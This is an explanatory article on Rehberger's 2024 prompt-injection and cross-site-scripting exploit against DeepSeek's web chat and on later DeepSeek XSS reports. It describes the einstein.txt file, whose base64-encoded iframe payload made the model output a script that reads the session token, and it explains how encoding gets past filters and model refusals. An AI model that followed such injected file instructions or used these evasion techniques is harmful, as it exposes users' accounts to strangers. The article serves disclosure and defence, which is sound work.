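# Johann Rehberger's 2024 Prompt-Injection and Cross-Site Scripting Exploit Against DeepSeek's Web Chat

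## What happened, and what must a reader know to follow it?

In November 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to take over user accounts on the website where DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets the public chat with its large language models (programs that write text in response to text). When a user gave the chatbot a text file containing the attacker's instructions, those instructions led the model to write HTML, the code from which browsers build web pages, and the chat page ran it as code instead of displaying it. The code could read the user's session token, a secret string that keeps the user logged in and lets anyone who has it use the account. Rehberger reported the flaw, DeepSeek fixed it a day later, and he then published the method.

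Rehberger described the exploit on his blog, in Embrace the Red's *DeepSeek AI*. He began testing the site because of the release of DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2024) announced the model on 20 November. Rehberger's post says the release was about two weeks before the post, but the gap was at most ten days, because a news summary dated 30 November, Decrypt LOL's *New AI Model Released Amid Security Vulnerability Concerns* (2024), already covers the post. The discovery, the report and the fix therefore probably all fall within those ten days.

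### Rehberger and DeepSeek's chat

Rehberger worked in red teaming, the practice of attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points, before he turned to chatbots. An older index of Embrace the Red lists his book on red teaming, a post about cross-site scripting on Amazon's cloud console, several pieces on stealing browser cookies, and a series in which he built a small machine-learning system and then attacked it. The DeepSeek exploit draws on both web security and machine learning.

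In 2023 Rehberger turned to products built on language models and repeatedly found that text from a stranger could make a chatbot send a user's private data to the stranger's server. He presented cases from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference, in his talk *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*. Microsoft and Anthropic fixed the flaw in their products, while OpenAI, which received its first report on 9 April 2023, at first answered "won't fix", according to Embrace the Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. By the end of 2024 Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, listed eleven products in which he had found a leak through images alone, including Google's NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat.

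Rehberger's best-known project came after the DeepSeek case. In August 2025 he published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, mostly coding agents (systems that write and run software on a user's behalf), under the title The Month of AI Bugs. In *The Summer of Johann*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reviewed the reports from the first half of the month, which covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules. He noted that an alarming number of the flaws had not been fixed within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger gave vendors. A later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports that the month's work revealed more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. A year later, in *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, Willison described him as "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". Rehberger's reputation has some bearing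 on the DeepSeek case because most of the technical record comes from him.

The site Rehberger tested, chat.deepseek.com, offered at least two models in late November. DeepSeek had put V2.5, a general-purpose model, on the web in September (DeepSeek, 2024). It later added R1-Lite-Preview, which was limited to 50 messages a day and showed users its reasoning. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* described visible reasoning as rare. Rehberger does not say which model wrote the HTML in his demonstration.

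Document upload was a simpler feature but more important for the attack. Users could ask the chatbot to analyse documents they uploaded, and people often want help with documents that somebody else wrote. Rehberger was looking for a way for other people's text to reach the chatbot. Internet search would have been another, but DeepSeek (2024) added it to the web chat only on 10 December, after the fix.

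### How a model's reply becomes part of a web page

A web page reaches the browser as text containing both content and markup. Markup consists of tags, which are short codes in angle brackets that control how the browser presents the content. For example, `<b>` starts bold type and `</b>` ends it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Iceland and the model replies `<b>Reykjavik</b>`. What the user sees depends on how the page handles that reply. If the page treats it as plain text, the user sees the name with the `<b>` and `</b>` tags around it. If the page inserts it as HTML, the user sees the name in bold.

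Chat pages produce HTML because users expect headings, lists and tables. Models usually write these in Markdown, a shorthand in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and the page converts the Markdown into HTML before the browser draws it. Rehberger found a way to exploit even this ordinary conversion in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat* explains that Bing's page turned Markdown for an image into an HTML image tag, and a browser contacts the address in an image tag without waiting for a click. An attacker who could get the model to write an image address on the attacker's server, with words from the conversation added to the end, would receive those words.

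An image address can leak only what the model can write into it. Other kinds of HTML can carry JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run inside pages, and a script can read things that were never in the conversation, such as the session token.

When an attacker's script runs inside another user's page with that page's privileges, the flaw is cross-site scripting, or XSS. It is much older than chatbots. Web developers commonly sort it by the way the script arrives:

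- In reflected XSS the script travels in the victim's own request. A shop's search page, say, prints back the words that the visitor searched for. The attacker prepares a link with a script in place of the words, and the page that comes back to anyone who opens the link contains the script.
- In stored XSS the site saves the attacker's text, perhaps as a comment or a profile name, and serves it to everybody who later views that page. Nobody has to click on a special link.

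The DeepSeek flaw does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the script reached the page inside a reply that the model had generated from a file the victim supplied.

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme (normally HTTPS), host name and port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. A script in a page from one origin cannot read what a page from another origin has stored in the browser, so a malicious site in one tab cannot read the data of a chat in another. XSS gets around this restriction by running the attacker's script as part of the target page. A script injected into a page from chat.deepseek.com has the same access there as DeepSeek's own scripts, because the browser does not distinguish scripts by who wrote them.

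### Session tokens and where browsers keep them

HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate, does not link one request to the next. After a user logs in, the server therefore issues a session token, typically a long random string, which the browser sends with every later request. The server looks up the token to find the user's account, so the user does not have to type the password again.

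Developers often call this kind of token a "bearer" token because it works for anyone who holds it. A thief who copies it into another browser needs neither the password nor a login code sent to the owner's phone, because the owner has already logged in. A server can add other checks, such as on the device or network address, but Rehberger's experiments suggest that DeepSeek's server did not rely on any that would have stopped him. He wrote on Embrace the Red that taking over an account required only a single value, named userToken.

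Two common places for a site to keep such a token in the browser are a cookie and localStorage. A cookie is a small record that the browser automatically attaches to requests to the site that set it. If the site marks a cookie HttpOnly, the browser still sends it to the server but hides it from every script in the page. localStorage is a set of named values that belongs to one origin. It has no equivalent of HttpOnly, so any script running in the origin can read any value there with one short command.

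DeepSeek kept userToken in localStorage, where an injected script could read it directly. Many modern web applications store tokens this way. An HttpOnly cookie would have limited the damage but not prevented it. A script in the victim's open page could still send requests to the server, and the browser would attach the cookie to them. But the script could not copy the token for the attacker to use from another computer after the victim closed the tab.

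### Prompt injection

The XSS flaw alone was of limited use to an attacker. A user who gets the chatbot to write a script has attacked only their own account, as Rehberger remarked of his first success. To obtain another user's token, an attacker must get text into that user's conversation and get the model to act on it.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text, often to make a chatbot ignore or reveal its developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection is hidden or included in material that the user asks the model to process, such as a document or a web page. The user is then the victim and may not know the instruction is there.

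According to Rehberger, the American company Preamble was the first to find prompt injection and disclosed it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". Riley Goodside drew public attention to it later that year with prompts telling a model to ignore its previous directions, and Willison named it "prompt injection" in September.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form the following year in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that people had until then assumed the attacker was the one typing, and they showed on Bing's chatbot and their own test applications that it could be someone else. Bing Chat could read whatever page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and it followed instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. They also list emails, poisoned document collections, and text that a user copies from an attacker's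 site and pastes into a chat as possible routes. Rehberger's file resembles the last of these because the victim brings the attacker's text into the chat.

The weakness arises because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of an uploaded file as one continuous sequence, and generates a continuation of the whole. Products label the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But no separate mechanism enforces the labels. The model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which clever or merely unusual wording can overcome. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer execute a stranger's code.

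Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and a poorly written application passes it on as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as part of the command. Rehberger points out that developers have no such reliable fix for prompt injection. OpenAI had tried to build a kind of ranking of instructions into its gpt-4o-mini model. When Rehberger tested it in July 2024, he found that common injections still worked and concluded, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the developer's system instructions "are still not a security boundary". Four months later he assumed that DeepSeek's chatbot would be susceptible and looked only for a way to attack it.

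A harmless bold tag shows how the two flaws combine. Suppose the user in the earlier example uploads a stranger's travel notes on Iceland and asks for a summary, but the notes contain an instruction to reply with only the name of the capital between bold tags. If the model follows that instruction, the stranger has chosen the reply. If the page then shows the name in bold, the stranger has also placed working HTML in the user's page. A tag that carries a script could get there the same way, and in DeepSeek's chat that script could have read userToken.

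## How did an uploaded text file expose a user's session token?

Rehberger found the flaw in DeepSeek's page before he had a way to use it against another person. He started with a message he often tries on web applications built around a language model: "Print the xss cheat sheet in a bullet list. just payloads". An XSS cheat sheet is a list of HTML snippets that testers use to look for cross-site scripting. Each snippet puts a harmless script in a different place, because a site that blocks one version may miss another. A tester normally enters the snippets into a site's forms and watches for the pop-up box that most of the scripts open.

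The model's reply contained HTML tags. The chat page treated the reply as HTML, so a script ran in Rehberger's browser although he had not typed any tags himself. He wrote on Embrace the Red that one way to run a script was to use the `iframe` tag, which displays one web page inside another.

The test revealed a flaw in the page. Web developers have good reasons to ask for such a list, and a page that displays the reply as text would show them only odd-looking code.

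At this stage, the script could reach only the tester's own account. Security researchers call this self-XSS and usually treat it as minor, because an attacker would have to persuade victims to type the harmful request themselves.

### A way in and something to steal

To reach another person's account, Rehberger needed to get his text into that person's chat, which he could do through an uploaded document. He also needed to find data to steal that would give him access to the account. He used his browser's developer tools to look through the cookies and other data the site had stored on his computer, and after some experimenting he settled on userToken. He does not describe the experiments, but the usual method is to copy a value into a second browser that is not logged in and see whether the account opens.

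### What einstein.txt contained

Rehberger put his attack in a text file named einstein.txt. In it, he gave the model a "mission" to decode a base64 string and write only the result. Base64 is an encoding that turns any data into ordinary letters and digits. The string came next, followed by a final instruction not to include small talk or code formatting.

The file name suggests notes on the physicist, but the text Rehberger published consists only of the instruction and the string. A victim who read the file before uploading it would have seen an instruction to a chatbot in plain English. A real attacker would have had reason to hide the instruction in a longer document, and Rehberger does not report whether the model would still have followed it.

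The decoded text is a single HTML element of about 140 characters. It has these parts:

- **The frame and its address.** An `iframe` tag normally carries the web address of the page to display. Rehberger's address starts with `javascript:` and continues with program code. A browser that meets such an address runs the code instead of fetching a page.
- **The read of localStorage.** The code asks for the stored value named userToken.
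- **The read of cookies.** The code also asks for the page's cookies and receives those that the site has not marked HttpOnly. Rehberger already believed that userToken was enough, so the cookies were an extra.
- **The alert box.** The code joins both values to short labels and displays them in a pop-up box, which stays open until the user dismisses it. Nothing leaves the browser.
- **The words "Trust No AI".** They stand between the opening and closing tags, where current browsers do not display them.

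The ban on code formatting mattered because models usually put code inside a Markdown code block, and chat pages display the contents of a code block literally so that users can read and copy them. In a code block, the `iframe` tag would probably have appeared as text, and no script would have run. The request for "just payloads" in the first test may have helped in the same way.

### Why Rehberger encoded the HTML

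Base64 uses 64 characters: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash. An encoder splits every three bytes (24 bits) of data into four groups of six bits, and each of the 64 possible values of a group has its own character. The tag `<b>`, for example, becomes `PGI+`. If the last group of characters is too short, one or two equals signs fill it out. There is no key, so anybody can reverse the process. Language models can decode short strings themselves because their training data contains enough base64.

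Rehberger gave two reasons for using it. Obvious XSS code usually sets off a web application firewall, a program that blocks requests to a site if they resemble known attacks. Such code also leads many models and applications to refuse. He could have tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome a model's safety training, but a jailbreak usually needs much more text.

The method works when the model can read something that its defenses cannot. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injections, points out that a detector built on a smaller language model may not understand an encoding that the main model understands. A human reviewer may miss the instruction too. In one attack on the feature that lets Anthropic's Claude operate a computer, Claude rejected a destructive command written plainly in a PDF, but an attempt that encoded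 the command with base64 and ROT13, a simple letter substitution, succeeded. The paper adds that encoding can fail, because a filter can reject a string merely for looking suspicious.

It is unclear whether Rehberger needed base64 at DeepSeek. He reports no failed attempt with plain HTML, and in his first test the model wrote XSS code without any encoding. But his request in that test contained no HTML for a firewall to detect, whereas an unencoded file would have contained some. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes the case as showing how an injection gets past traditional XSS filters, though Rehberger's post does not establish that DeepSeek had such a filter. Base64 also hid the HTML only on its way to the model, since the reply contained it unencoded.

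### Why the script could read the chat's storage

A frame holds a separate document inside the page. If that document comes from another site, the browser stops it from accessing the surrounding page's data. The HTML Standard, the set of rules that browsers follow, explains why a script in a frame could read DeepSeek's localStorage. WHATWG, a group founded by browser makers, maintains the standard.

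When a page adds a frame, the browser first creates a blank document inside it. This document has no web address to take an origin from, so the browser gives it the origin of the page that created it. The empty frame in DeepSeek's chat therefore started with the origin of chat.deepseek.com.

The browser then processes the address in the tag, following a special procedure that WHATWG's *Navigation and session history* sets out for addresses that start with `javascript:`. The browser compares the origin of the page that supplied the address with the origin of the document now in the frame, and stops if they differ. This check prevents a page from running its code inside a frame that shows another site. In Rehberger's case both origins were DeepSeek's. The browser next checks the site's Content Security Policy, if any, and then runs the code in the frame's existing document without making a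 network request. An alert box returns no text to load as a new page, so the frame stays blank.

The script thus ran with the chat page's origin, and under WHATWG's *Web storage* it opened the same localStorage area as DeepSeek's own code. If a frame is sandboxed, the browser instead gives it an artificial origin that matches no other, and a script there gets an error when it tries to open localStorage. But whoever writes a frame's tag normally decides whether to sandbox it, and the attacker wrote this tag.

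These rules follow from the general assumption, in the WHATWG standard's section on origins, that parties sharing an origin trust each other and have the same authority. This assumption is reasonable as long as the site's developers control what goes into their pages.

The victim did not have to click on anything in the reply, because browsers run a script in a frame's address on their own. One of the automated tests that browser makers share, which Mozilla's code index Searchfox displays, adds such a frame to a page and succeeds only if the script runs and reaches the surrounding page. Browsers run the script even when a page adds the frame through innerHTML, a common way of inserting HTML into a loaded page, whereas they do not run the more obvious `script` tag if it is added that way.

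### What had to hold for the attack to work

For an attacker to take over someone's account in this way, all of these conditions had to hold:

- The victim was logged in to chat.deepseek.com in a browser, so that localStorage held a valid userToken.
- The victim uploaded the stranger's file and had the model process it.
- No filter stopped the file before its text reached the model.
- The model followed the instruction in the file, whatever the victim had asked for.
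- The model decoded the string accurately enough to leave working HTML, and it neither refused nor put the result in a code block.
- The page inserted the reply as raw HTML and left the frame's address intact.
- No Content Security Policy prevented the script from running.
- The script could send the token to a server that the attacker controlled.
- DeepSeek's server accepted the token from the attacker's computer while it was still valid.

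Rehberger's demonstration met all of these conditions except the last two, with himself as the victim. An attacker could rely on the page to insert raw HTML every time, but the model's replies vary, and a single wrong character in the decoded tag might have broken the attack. Rehberger does not report how many attempts he made, so his success proves that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. An attacker could have made up for a low success rate by sending the file to many people.

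The victim had the least to do, and a user could hardly have known that a text file could run code in a web page, because text files are normally among the safest things to open.

### From a token on the screen to a stolen account

Rehberger's published payload displayed the token in an alert box on the victim's screen. He noted that it did not send the token to another server, but said that this step would be easy to add and left it to his readers. His title and conclusion nevertheless describe an account takeover, which would require sending the token to the attacker and then using it to access the account.

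The first is getting the token out of the browser. Scripts in web pages contact servers all the time, so Rehberger was very probably right that this would have been easy. The one plausible obstacle is a Content Security Policy, which can limit the addresses a page may contact. If DeepSeek had such a policy, it let the script run, but an alert box cannot test whether it also restricted outgoing traffic.

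The second step is using the token elsewhere. The evidence that this works is Rehberger's statement, based on his own experiments, that userToken was all he needed. He had little reason to get this wrong, and the claim is easy to check with one's own account. But he did not publish a demonstration in which one person's file gave him control of another person's account.

Early news coverage described account takeover only as a possibility. The Hacker News reported that the flaw "could permit" an attacker to take control of an account, according to the excerpt in Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024). Later papers left out the "could". The attack diagram by McHugh and colleagues ends with the extraction of login tokens and session data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*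 (2025) that the script stole the userToken and sent it to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) repeats this account almost word for word.

Those last two papers cite only Rehberger's post for the case, and the post does not show the token being sent. Rehberger is an author of the 2025 paper, and his blog is among the affiliations on the 2026 one, so he may have tested the sending step in private. It seems more likely that the papers describe what a real attacker would do without marking it as hypothetical.

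Their description has two other inaccuracies. It has the attacker uploading the file, but in Rehberger's scenario the victim uploads it. It also has the file instructing the AI to decode and execute the script, but the instruction in einstein.txt was only to decode and write it. The browser executed the script because the page presented the model's text output as HTML.

### Reflected or stored XSS

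*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) classifies the DeepSeek case as reflected XSS with a language model in the middle. The attacker's text goes to the model, and the page immediately inserts the resulting script with the response. Unlike in ordinary reflected XSS, the model transforms the text first, so the reply contained readable HTML even though Rehberger's file did not.

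They say the same attack would become stored XSS if an application saved the model's reply, for example in a support ticket, comment, report or chat history, and later displayed it to another user without removing the script. A support agent who opened a ticket written by a chatbot could then be the victim without ever seeing the original file.

They also mention DOM-based XSS, in which the page's own JavaScript inserts untrusted text in an unsafe way. Chat pages commonly receive the reply as data and use a script to add it to the conversation on the screen, so DeepSeek's flaw may have been DOM-based as well. Confirming this would require the page's code from November 2024, which Rehberger's post does not include.

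The post also doesn't mention whether the script ran again when the user reopened the conversation. If DeepSeek saved the reply and the page inserted it the same way each time, the script would have run on every visit, even without the file. That would have been close to stored XSS, although only the user who uploaded the file would have been exposed, unless someone else could open the same chat.

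It is also unclear which model was involved, which matters because DeepSeek's V2.5 and R1-Lite-Preview may have differed in how readily they followed a file's instructions or decoded base64. Rehberger reports no attack on a real user, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because a thief with a valid token can look much like the account's owner to the server.

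## How was the flaw reported and fixed, and did similar flaws return?

Rehberger could not find a dedicated way to report a security problem to DeepSeek, so he used the app's "Contact Us" feature. He wrote on Embrace the Red that he and the company exchanged a few messages and that DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later. He also praised the team for its speed.

A one-day fix is fast for the field, and many vendors were far slower during Rehberger's later Month of AI Bugs. A website is easier to fix than installed software because visitors get the corrected page the next time their browser loads it. This is presumably why he felt free to publish a working attack file within days.

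Neither Rehberger nor DeepSeek has said publicly what the company changed. DeepSeek may have stopped the chat page from inserting replies as raw HTML, or it may have made a narrower change, such as blocking frames, that would have left similar attacks open. Rehberger does not describe retesting his file after the repair, although researchers usually do so before they call a flaw fixed.

DeepSeek appears to have made no public statement about the flaw, and the flaw has no CVE number. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each listed vulnerability its own number. AKAOMA's *deepseek CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) lists two entries for the company as of the end of March 2026, the earlier from September 2025. A third, OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), concerns DeepSeek's coding tool. The catalogue mainly helps people find and update vulnerable software on their own machines, and only DeepSeek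 could install the repair for the 2024 flaw, so the lack of a number does not mean that the flaw was minor.

The security press covered the story on 9 December 2024. The summary in The Hacker News' *DeepSeek*, the outlet's collection of articles on the company, describes the flaw as "now-patched" and follows Rehberger's account from his request for an XSS cheat sheet to the search for a token. The article, which also covered a prompt injection flaw in Anthropic's Claude, does not independently confirm that the DeepSeek flaw was fixed.

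### DeepSeek's reporting channel since then

DeepSeek now has an email address for security reports. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment of the company's openness by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, notes that a "report a vulnerability" button at the bottom of DeepSeek's home page leads to security@deepseek.com. It is unclear when DeepSeek added the button. Rehberger mentions looking for a reporting option but not where he looked, so he could have missed one on the home page.

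The address came with few published rules. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek zero for each of these:

- a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws
- a disclosure policy, which tells them how to report a flaw and when they may publish it
- a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith
- a protocol for reporting security incidents

A company could earn the first three points by stating that it had no such program or policy, so those zeros reflect a lack of disclosure as much as bad practice. The graders had a more specific objection on safe harbor, because DeepSeek's terms of use forbid vulnerability research.

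DeepSeek's terms, last updated on 27 March (DeepSeek, 2026), still bar users from "attempting to probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities" without permission. They also still direct general complaints and suggestions to the "Contact Us" button. Someone who repeated Rehberger's first test today without permission would probably break the terms, even on their own account, but would have a security address to write to. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* for its coding tool, Harness, asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in the tool to report it privately to a separate address. It also warns that the agent may carry out commands embedded in the content it reads.

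### Two reports in early 2025

At least five more XSS reports about DeepSeek became public in 2025. None of them shows the chat page again inserting raw HTML from a model's reply and running a script with the origin chat.deepseek.com, as happened in 2024. Some are too vague to rule out that the flaw returned.

The first two came within a day of each other, when DeepSeek had suddenly become famous. On 28 January 2025 The Hacker News called its app "top-rated" and reported that the company was limiting new registrations because of large-scale attacks. Many more people were testing the site than in November, which alone could explain a cluster of reports.

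On 31 January a researcher using the name iownrena found a flaw in a page on cdn.deepseek.com, a separate host from the chat. Browsers let pages from different origins exchange messages through postMessage, and the receiving page is supposed to check who sent each one. iownrena's *DOM-Based XSS Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that DeepSeek's page checked only that the message contained a single item named `__deepseekCodeBlock`. The page then wrote the item's contents into the document as HTML, including any script.

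An attacker could therefore build a website that loaded DeepSeek's page in a frame and sent it a script. The victim only had to visit the attacker's site. The attack needed no uploaded file, no prompt injection and no language model.

The script ran with the origin cdn.deepseek.com, so it could not read userToken in the chat's localStorage. It could, however, read any cookie set for all of deepseek.com unless the cookie was HttpOnly. iownrena listed the theft of cookies and session tokens as possible consequences but demonstrated only an alert box showing the page's origin. The report marks the flaw as resolved but gives no date or description of the fix.

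The item's name suggests that the page was meant to run code blocks from the chat, so that a user who had asked for a small web page could see it working. If so, iownrena's advice to clean the HTML and display it as text would have disabled the feature. Checking the sender would have stopped other sites from using the page and kept the feature working.

The next day, another researcher posted a bug report on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss its faults. 0xSaikat (2025), in *[BUG] XSS Vulnerability in DeepSeek AI*, gave an `iframe` tag that opened an alert box as soon as the frame loaded. Of the five reports, this one looks most like Rehberger's, because it also uses a frame that needs no click.

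It is hard to tell whether this was the same flaw. The tag is supposed to go into "an input field" that displays its contents unsafely, but the instructions don't identify the field or the page. The alert box showed a fixed message instead of the page's origin, so it doesn't show what the script could have read. The flaw was serious and closely related to the 2024 one if the script ran in the chat page, but it may have been harmless if the script ran in the page for testing code.

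GitHub shows the report as closed, and two commenters pointed to an earlier report, number 514. One of them wrote on 6 February that the two reports were exactly the same and that the problem was "already known and triaged", meaning assessed and given a priority. The page does not identify this commenter as a DeepSeek employee or describe a fix.

### A link that needed a click

The third report concerned links in the chat. It probably dates from May 2025, since the name of a screenshot file from N45HT, a security team with an Indonesian website, contains the date 9 May. The team asked the chatbot to render this piece of Markdown:

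`[Click](JavaScript://google.com%0aalert(document.domain))`

Markdown puts the text of a link in square brackets and its address in parentheses. Here the address is a small JavaScript program. Two slashes start a comment, which the browser ignores up to the end of the line, so `google.com` only makes the address look more ordinary. The characters `%0a` stand for a line break, which ends the comment, and the browser then runs the alert command that follows.

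N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* describes how DeepSeek's page turned this into a working link without changing the address. The user had to click the link, and modern browsers generally required holding down Ctrl too, because the page set links to open in a new tab. The team typed the Markdown themselves and did not show a way to put the link into someone else's chat. When a reader asked in Indonesian whether this counted as a bug, the site's administrator called it low-severity stored XSS.

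Rehberger's frame and N45HT's link both used an address starting with `javascript:`, which the page took from a chat reply. Six months after the 2024 repair, the page either still accepted such addresses in links or had begun to accept them again. The original repair may still have been sound, because inserting raw HTML and failing to check the addresses of Markdown links are separate mistakes, and a developer can fix one without noticing the other. But the later flaw suggests that, after Rehberger's report, DeepSeek did not review everything its page did with the model's text.

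The N45HT team reported the link to DeepSeek and says the company then changed its Markdown processing to remove such scripts. Of the five reports, only N45HT's describes what DeepSeek did in response.

### The dispute over CVE-2025-26210

The first CVE catalogue entry for any of these flaws appeared on 3 September 2025 and changed substantially within a week. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the catalogue, had reserved the entry's number on 7 February, a week after the two early reports. The first description, shown in the change history of OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), was a vague account of XSS in "DeepSeek R1 through V3.1" that let a remote attacker run code through "unspecified input fields". The entry carried a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

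Two days later MITRE rewrote the description. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) now states that the script ran on run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com and that some third parties call this "intended behavior". The entry is tagged "disputed". It does not identify the third parties or include a statement from DeepSeek.

Their argument depends on the host's address. Judging by its name, the host exists to run HTML from the chat. If a user asks the chatbot for a simple game, for example, the browser has to run the game's script somewhere for the user to play it. This host has a different origin from chat.deepseek.com, so the browser should keep the script away from the chat's localStorage and userToken. The host is also outside the parent domain deepseek.com, so scripts on it can't reach cookies set for that domain, whereas scripts on the cdn.deepseek.com page could.

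The third parties seem to be right, at least about what the entry describes. Running a script on a host built for running scripts does not show that an attacker has gained anything. To show a real flaw, the finder would have to reach the chat's origin or other users' data from there, and the entry mentions neither. A script on that host could still display a fake DeepSeek login form, for example, but that is far less serious than what Rehberger demonstrated.

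The original finding may have been more serious than the entry now suggests. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2025), an automated check from 26 October, gives the domain's age as 243 days, which would place its registration in late February 2025. The scanned address ends in `/usercontent/usercontent.html`, the same path as the page that iownrena had reported on cdn.deepseek.com. If the age is right, DeepSeek probably moved the feature to a separate domain after the early reports, and MITRE reserved the CVE number before the new domain existed. The finder may then have first seen the script run somewhere less isolated. This is a guess based on weak evidence, because the same scan elsewhere lists the domain's age as unavailable.

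The severity score changed less than the description did. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, supplies the score and lowered it from 9.8 to 8.8 on 8 September, solely because the attack requires some action by the victim. The score is still based on a complete loss of confidentiality, which makes little sense for a script that cannot reach the chat. James Brine's *CNNVD-202509-338 Information* (2025), a third-party copy of the Chinese national database's entry, lists the hazard as "Low" but keeps the older, more alarming description.

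The entry is also misleading about what is vulnerable. It lists R1 and V3.1, which are language models, but the script ran in a web page. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only the models R1, V2 and V3 as vulnerable products. Anyone can download these models and run them without DeepSeek's website, and the reported behaviour does not arise when they do. A company that checks its software against such lists could be warned about a model that is not at fault, and replacing the model would not change the web page.

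### Scripts in images

The last of the five reports, from December 2025, is about SVG images. An SVG file consists of text with tags, much like HTML, so a language model can write one. It can also contain JavaScript. Browsers do not run this JavaScript when a page displays the file as an ordinary image, but they can run it when a page inserts the SVG's tags into its own HTML.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-63872* (2025) is little more than one sentence long. It states that DeepSeek V3.2 allows scripts to run through SVG content that the model generates. As in Rehberger's case, the model writes the markup and the browser runs it. MITRE does not specify the host, so it is unclear whether the script could reach userToken or ran on the separate domain. The entry again names a model, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-63872* (2025) lists version 3.2 as the vulnerable product.

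CISA scored this flaw at 6.1, assuming that an attacker could read and change only a limited amount of data. Oddly, a script on a domain built for scripts scored 8.8, higher than this flaw, which nobody has publicly disputed. The two scores are based on different assumptions about the damage, so they don't show which flaw is worse.

The host matters more because DeepSeek's 2026 terms let users share a conversation through a link that anyone can open. If a shared conversation displayed the image in the same unsafe way, and in the chat's own origin, the script could run for every logged-in visitor without any of them uploading a file. No public evidence shows that anyone tried this. CISA recorded no known exploitation, and the entry lists no fix or response from DeepSeek.

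## Was the fault in the model or in the web page, and what would have stopped it?

The model followed an instruction in a stranger's file, and the chat page ran the model's reply as code. Researchers who have written about the case disagree about which failure matters more, and therefore about what developers should fix.

Rehberger's first test involved no prompt injection, so the page was unsafe even when the model did what its user wanted. If the page had displayed replies as text, a model that obeyed einstein.txt would not have endangered the account.

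### An old flaw or a new threat

In *Trust No AI*, written soon after he published the exploit, Rehberger similarly tells developers that they cannot trust a model's output and must encode it for the place where it will appear. He cites DeepSeek as an example of the harm. He observes that vendors seemed to have settled on warning users that AI makes mistakes. Such a warning would not have helped here, because the script ran before the victim could judge the reply.

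Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian extend the argument to eight old web flaws, including SQL injection and XSS. They conclude that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw and seldom creates the flaw. They call the model in some systems a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. That term fits DeepSeek's chat loosely at best, since the model had no access to the token and its only privilege was that the page would run code in its output.

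A survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, also describes models as intermediaries that spread and amplify older web flaws. It matches AI risks to entries in CWE, MITRE's catalogue of types of software weakness. DeepSeek's flaw belongs under two of these risks, because the survey lists XSS under prompt injection and failure to encode output under improper output handling.

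McHugh and colleagues, who work for the AI guardrail vendor Preamble, put more weight on what is new. They argue that attacks like this one defeat traditional XSS protections for two main reasons. First, input validation focuses on what users provide and neglects what the AI writes, which is a fair criticism of many applications. Second, they say Content Security Policy (CSP) filters "whitelist AI-generated content as trusted", but they cite no source for this, and CSP does not work that way.

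### What a Content Security Policy can block

A site sends its Content Security Policy (CSP) to the browser with the page. The policy lists which resources the page may use. It can identify permitted scripts by their address, by a fingerprint of their exact text, or by a nonce, which is a random value that the server generates for each page and adds to its own script tags. CSP has no category for text from an AI, and the browser cannot detect who or what wrote a script.

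A strict policy might look like this:

`script-src 'nonce-4f9a1c'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'`

The first rule lets the browser run only scripts whose tags carry the nonce 4f9a1c. The others block plugins and one way of redirecting the page's own scripts. Under this policy, the browser would have refused the `javascript:` address in Rehberger's frame, because such an address cannot carry a nonce.

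Many sites use weaker policies. Developers often add the option `'unsafe-inline'`, which permits scripts written directly into the page, because older code depends on them. A browser would then run a script from the model, just as it would run one from a comment or a profile name. McHugh and colleagues may have had this in mind.

CSP is less dependable once a script is running. A policy can restrict which servers a page contacts in the background, but the script can usually still redirect the tab to the attacker's address with the token added to the end.

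In the attack diagram by McHugh and colleagues, one step is that the application displays the AI's output "without XSS validation". That flaw is an old one, which undercuts their emphasis on novelty. Yet their proposed defences concentrate on screening input and keeping untrusted text from controlling the model, and they do not mention encoding the output. They are right that the model makes the attack harder to catch in the input, since a file with no HTML tags can lead to a reply that contains one.

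### Complete mediation and secure information flow

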